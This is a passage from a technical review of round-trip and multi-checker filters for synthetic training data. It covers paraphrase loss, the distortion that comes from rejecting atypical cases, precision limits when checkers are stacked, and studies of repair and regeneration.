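CycleGAN develops its signal because training adjusts F to reduce the error in G's output, which strengthens any pattern that G can use. Most filters use models whose parameters stay fixed during filtering. The generator gets no feedback from the checker, so a code has little opportunity to develop between them. The risk could return if a developer repeatedly trains new generators on the pairs that passed, since each round would favour outputs that suit the checker.

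### Good pairs that return in different words

Somers points out that even two skilled human translators would rarely reproduce a text word for word. In one of Moon's examples, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". It scored 98 on SBERT but only 15 out of 100 on BLEU, near the bottom of the 1,997 sentences in the test.

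The back-translation model may also be the weaker of the two. Somers describes an acceptable Italian translation of "Select this link to look at our home page" that came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". A round-trip filter would count the errors in the back-translated English against the Italian.

A word-overlap rule also makes the remaining data less varied. Aji, Fatyanosa and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in paraphrases in *ParaCotta*. They had a model translate each sentence in several ways, paired the two versions that differed most, and kept only pairs with a BLEU score between 20 and 80, mainly to remove those whose meanings had drifted apart. They didn't use a round trip, but their word-overlap rule was similar.

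| Indonesian paraphrases | Human rating of similarity in meaning | BLEU between the two versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data before filtering | 92.5 | 28.1 |
| Data after filtering | 96.6 | 40.5 |
| Output of a model trained on unfiltered data | 83.5 | 32.8 |
| Output of a model trained on filtered data | 88.9 | 48.0 |

The filter improved accuracy, but the trained model also learned to change fewer words, which defeats part of the purpose of a paraphrase. BLEU also measured meaning poorly, correlating at only 0.21 with the human ratings.

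Round-trip filters would remove some kinds of text more often than others. The main benchmark by Skorobogat and colleagues translates each English text through four other languages and back into English. Averaged over 22 model versions, 62% of texts testing basic meaning passed, compared with 31% of informal texts. If this test were used as a filter on an equal mix of the two, it would keep twice as many basic-meaning texts as informal ones. Many of the informal texts probably failed because the translations were bad, so these figures don't show how many good translations a filter would lose.

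Ambiguous items fail for a different reason, since the checker may choose another valid reading. Examples include broad search queries and the database question about procedures "costing more than $5,000".

### How rejection removes unusual cases

CausalSynth shows how a filter can distort a dataset even if every text it discards is bad. Language models tend to replace unusual facts with more familiar ones, so if the values describe a person with a high income and low spending, the model may write that the person spends a lot. The extraction program will correctly reject the text, but if the developer then moves on to the next set of values, the unusual person will be missing from the data.

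Let P(v) be the original share of cases with values v, and let φ(v) be the chance that such a case produces a text that passes. After filtering, its share is

P(v) × φ(v) / (average of φ over all cases).

The shares stay the same only if φ is the same for every case. φ varied widely in the intensive-care experiment, where Cheng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to write the notes. On the first attempt, 82% of typical cases passed but only 18% of atypical ones did.

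The paper gives conflicting figures for how common atypical cases were. The figure in the text is 6%, but the overall pass rate of 66% implies 25%, which also matches the reported size of the distortion. The table uses the 25% figure to estimate the share of atypical cases in the data that passed.

| Model writing the notes | Attempts | Typical cases that passed | Atypical cases that passed | Atypical share of the kept data |
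| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 82% | 18% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Up to 10 | 99% | 88% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 55% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Up to 10 | 89% | 58% | 18% |

With a single attempt, the share of atypical cases fell from 25% to 7%. If the 6% figure for the starting share is right, it fell to about 1.4%, a similar relative loss. In a medical dataset, the missing cases may be the ones a diagnostic system most needs to learn.

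After each failed attempt, the system prompts the model for a new note and identifies the values that were wrong. The system logs cases that still fail after ten attempts, so the developer knows what is missing. The developer can then give the surviving atypical examples more weight in training or pass the failed cases to a larger model.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a proof that repeated attempts never increase the distortion if feedback doesn't lower the chance of success and gives hard cases at least as large a relative gain as easy ones. This is not true in general. Suppose two cases are equally common and pass 40% and 50% of the time on the first attempt. If a second attempt always works for the harder case and works half the time for the easier one, their total pass rates become 100% and 75%. Both conditions hold, but the harder case now makes up 57% of the kept data, which is further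 from the correct 50% than the 44% after one attempt. The measurements in the table still show that feedback worked well in practice.

### Why adding checkers eventually backfires

A developer might hope to remove more bad pairs by using several checkers and requiring all of them to recover the original. Suppose that a share c of the bad pairs contain shared errors that pass every checker. The other bad pairs pass each checker with probability q, and good pairs pass each with probability r. If the results are independent, the chances of passing all k checkers are

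good pairs: r^k
bad pairs: c + (1 − c)q^k.

As k grows, the second term of the lower formula shrinks towards zero, but c stays constant. The chance that a good pair survives keeps falling. The table starts with 600 good and 400 bad pairs and uses r = 0.8, q = 0.3 and c = 0.2. The last column shows what the precision would be without shared errors.

| Checkers | Good pairs kept | Bad pairs kept | Precision | Precision if c = 0 |
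| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 480 | 176 | 73% | 80% |
| 2 | 384 | 109 | 78% | 91% |
| 3 | 307 | 89 | 78% | 97% |
| 5 | 197 | 81 | 71% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 101 | 80 | 56% | nearly 100% |

The second checker helps because it removes 67 bad pairs. Going from three checkers to five removes only 8 more bad pairs but 110 good ones. With eight checkers, precision is below the original 60%, because a bad pair is now more likely to pass than a good one. Nie and colleagues saw a similar fall when they went from three to five iterations in their UQ cascade, although their samples were small.

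If all the checkers reject the same 20% of good pairs, adding more checkers doesn't lower recall below 80%. Real filters probably fall between this case and fully independent failures, since some pairs are hard for every model and others fail by chance.

Reducing c improves precision more than adding checkers does. If half of the shared errors became ordinary ones, c would fall to 0.1 and two checkers would reach 84% precision.

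### What the remedies can and can't fix

The table shows which causes each remedy could address in principle.

| Why the bad pair passes | Checker from another model family | Control without the generated side | Separate check of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared error | Helps if the new model lacks the error | No help | Helps if the new check lacks the error |
| Copying | Little help | No help | A language or copying test can catch it |
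| Repair by the checker | Helps if the new model guesses less | Helps if the context alone is enough | Can catch missing details |
| Fault in the given side | No help | No help | Helps only if it also tests the given side |
| Ignored quality | No help | No help | Helps if it tests that quality |
| Hidden signal | Likely to help | No help | May not notice the signal |

The calculation above suggests that using a different model as the checker should reduce shared errors, but no study seems to have measured by how much in a filter. The closest evidence from translation is Moon's comparison of checkers, which measured agreement with human ratings, not shared errors. In the UQ tests, requiring models from two companies to agree gave the highest precision but lowered recall. A different company's model may still have learned from much of the same web text.

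Allamanis and colleagues' lift measures how much better the checker does with the generated side than without it. It can expose pairs that pass because the context reveals the answer. But a high lift shows only that the generated side carries information, which may be incorrect. A consistent left-right swap, a copy or a hidden code would also have a high lift, because the checker relies on the generated side each time.

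Looser matching can recover paraphrases, but it doesn't catch shared errors and may admit new mistakes. For values expressed in free text, CausalSynth uses a model to judge whether the note supports each one, and a threshold sets how confident that model must be. Cheng and colleagues measured the trade-off on 500 hand-checked samples. At a threshold of 0.95, precision was 99.8% and recall 78.2%. Lowering it to 0.70 raised recall to 99.2% but reduced precision to 87.1%. A threshold of 0.85 kept most of the good texts and let in few bad ones, with precision and recall both about 96%.

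*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested two checks on synthetic questions and answers about contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. One compares the claims in each answer with the source passage, and the other rates general quality without the source. Neither makes a round trip, but the experiment shows whether different checks find different problems.

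The two checks mostly rejected different pairs. Depending on the models, 23% to 32% of the pairs that failed at least one check failed both. In one setting, the source check rejected 26% of all pairs and the quality check rejected 54%. If the checks were independent, about 14% of pairs would fail both, and 18% did. The checks were therefore close to independent, which is useful in a second check.

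Independence isn't enough, because two checks that rejected pairs at random would overlap just as little. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted faults in about a fifth of the pairs, which gives a better test. With the two larger generators, the checks caught 82% to 90% of answers that contradicted the source or belonged to the wrong subject area. But they caught only 24% to 42% of faulty instructions, so most of those passed both checks. The checks also rejected many pairs without planted faults, though some of these may have had natural ones.

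In the same study, a repair system diagnosed each failure and tried to fix it, for example by telling the model to use only the source passage. This produced 19,940 usable pairs, compared with 14,047 when failures were discarded. With the largest generator, 88.5% of pairs were accepted after repair, compared with 72.2% after retrying without a diagnosis.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that repair was much better than simple retries at keeping out planted faults, rejecting 89.3% of the affected pairs compared with 48.7%. These figures don't seem comparable. If repair had finally rejected 89.3% of the affected pairs and, as reported, 29.3% of the others, it would have rejected about 41% of all pairs, but it rejected only 11.5%. About 41% is close to the share that failed before any repair, so the 89.3% may also have been measured at that stage. The figure for simple retries matches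 the final data, though some of those retries may have replaced a planted fault with a good answer.

Adding the repaired pairs did not clearly improve the models. With the largest generator, a model trained on data that included them scored 0.559 for word overlap with reference answers, compared with 0.576 after ordinary filtering and 0.573 with no filter. Differences this small could be noise, and all the models came from the Qwen family. Regeneration looks more useful for recovering unusual cases that the dataset would otherwise lack, as in CausalSynth, than for adding more examples of the same kind.
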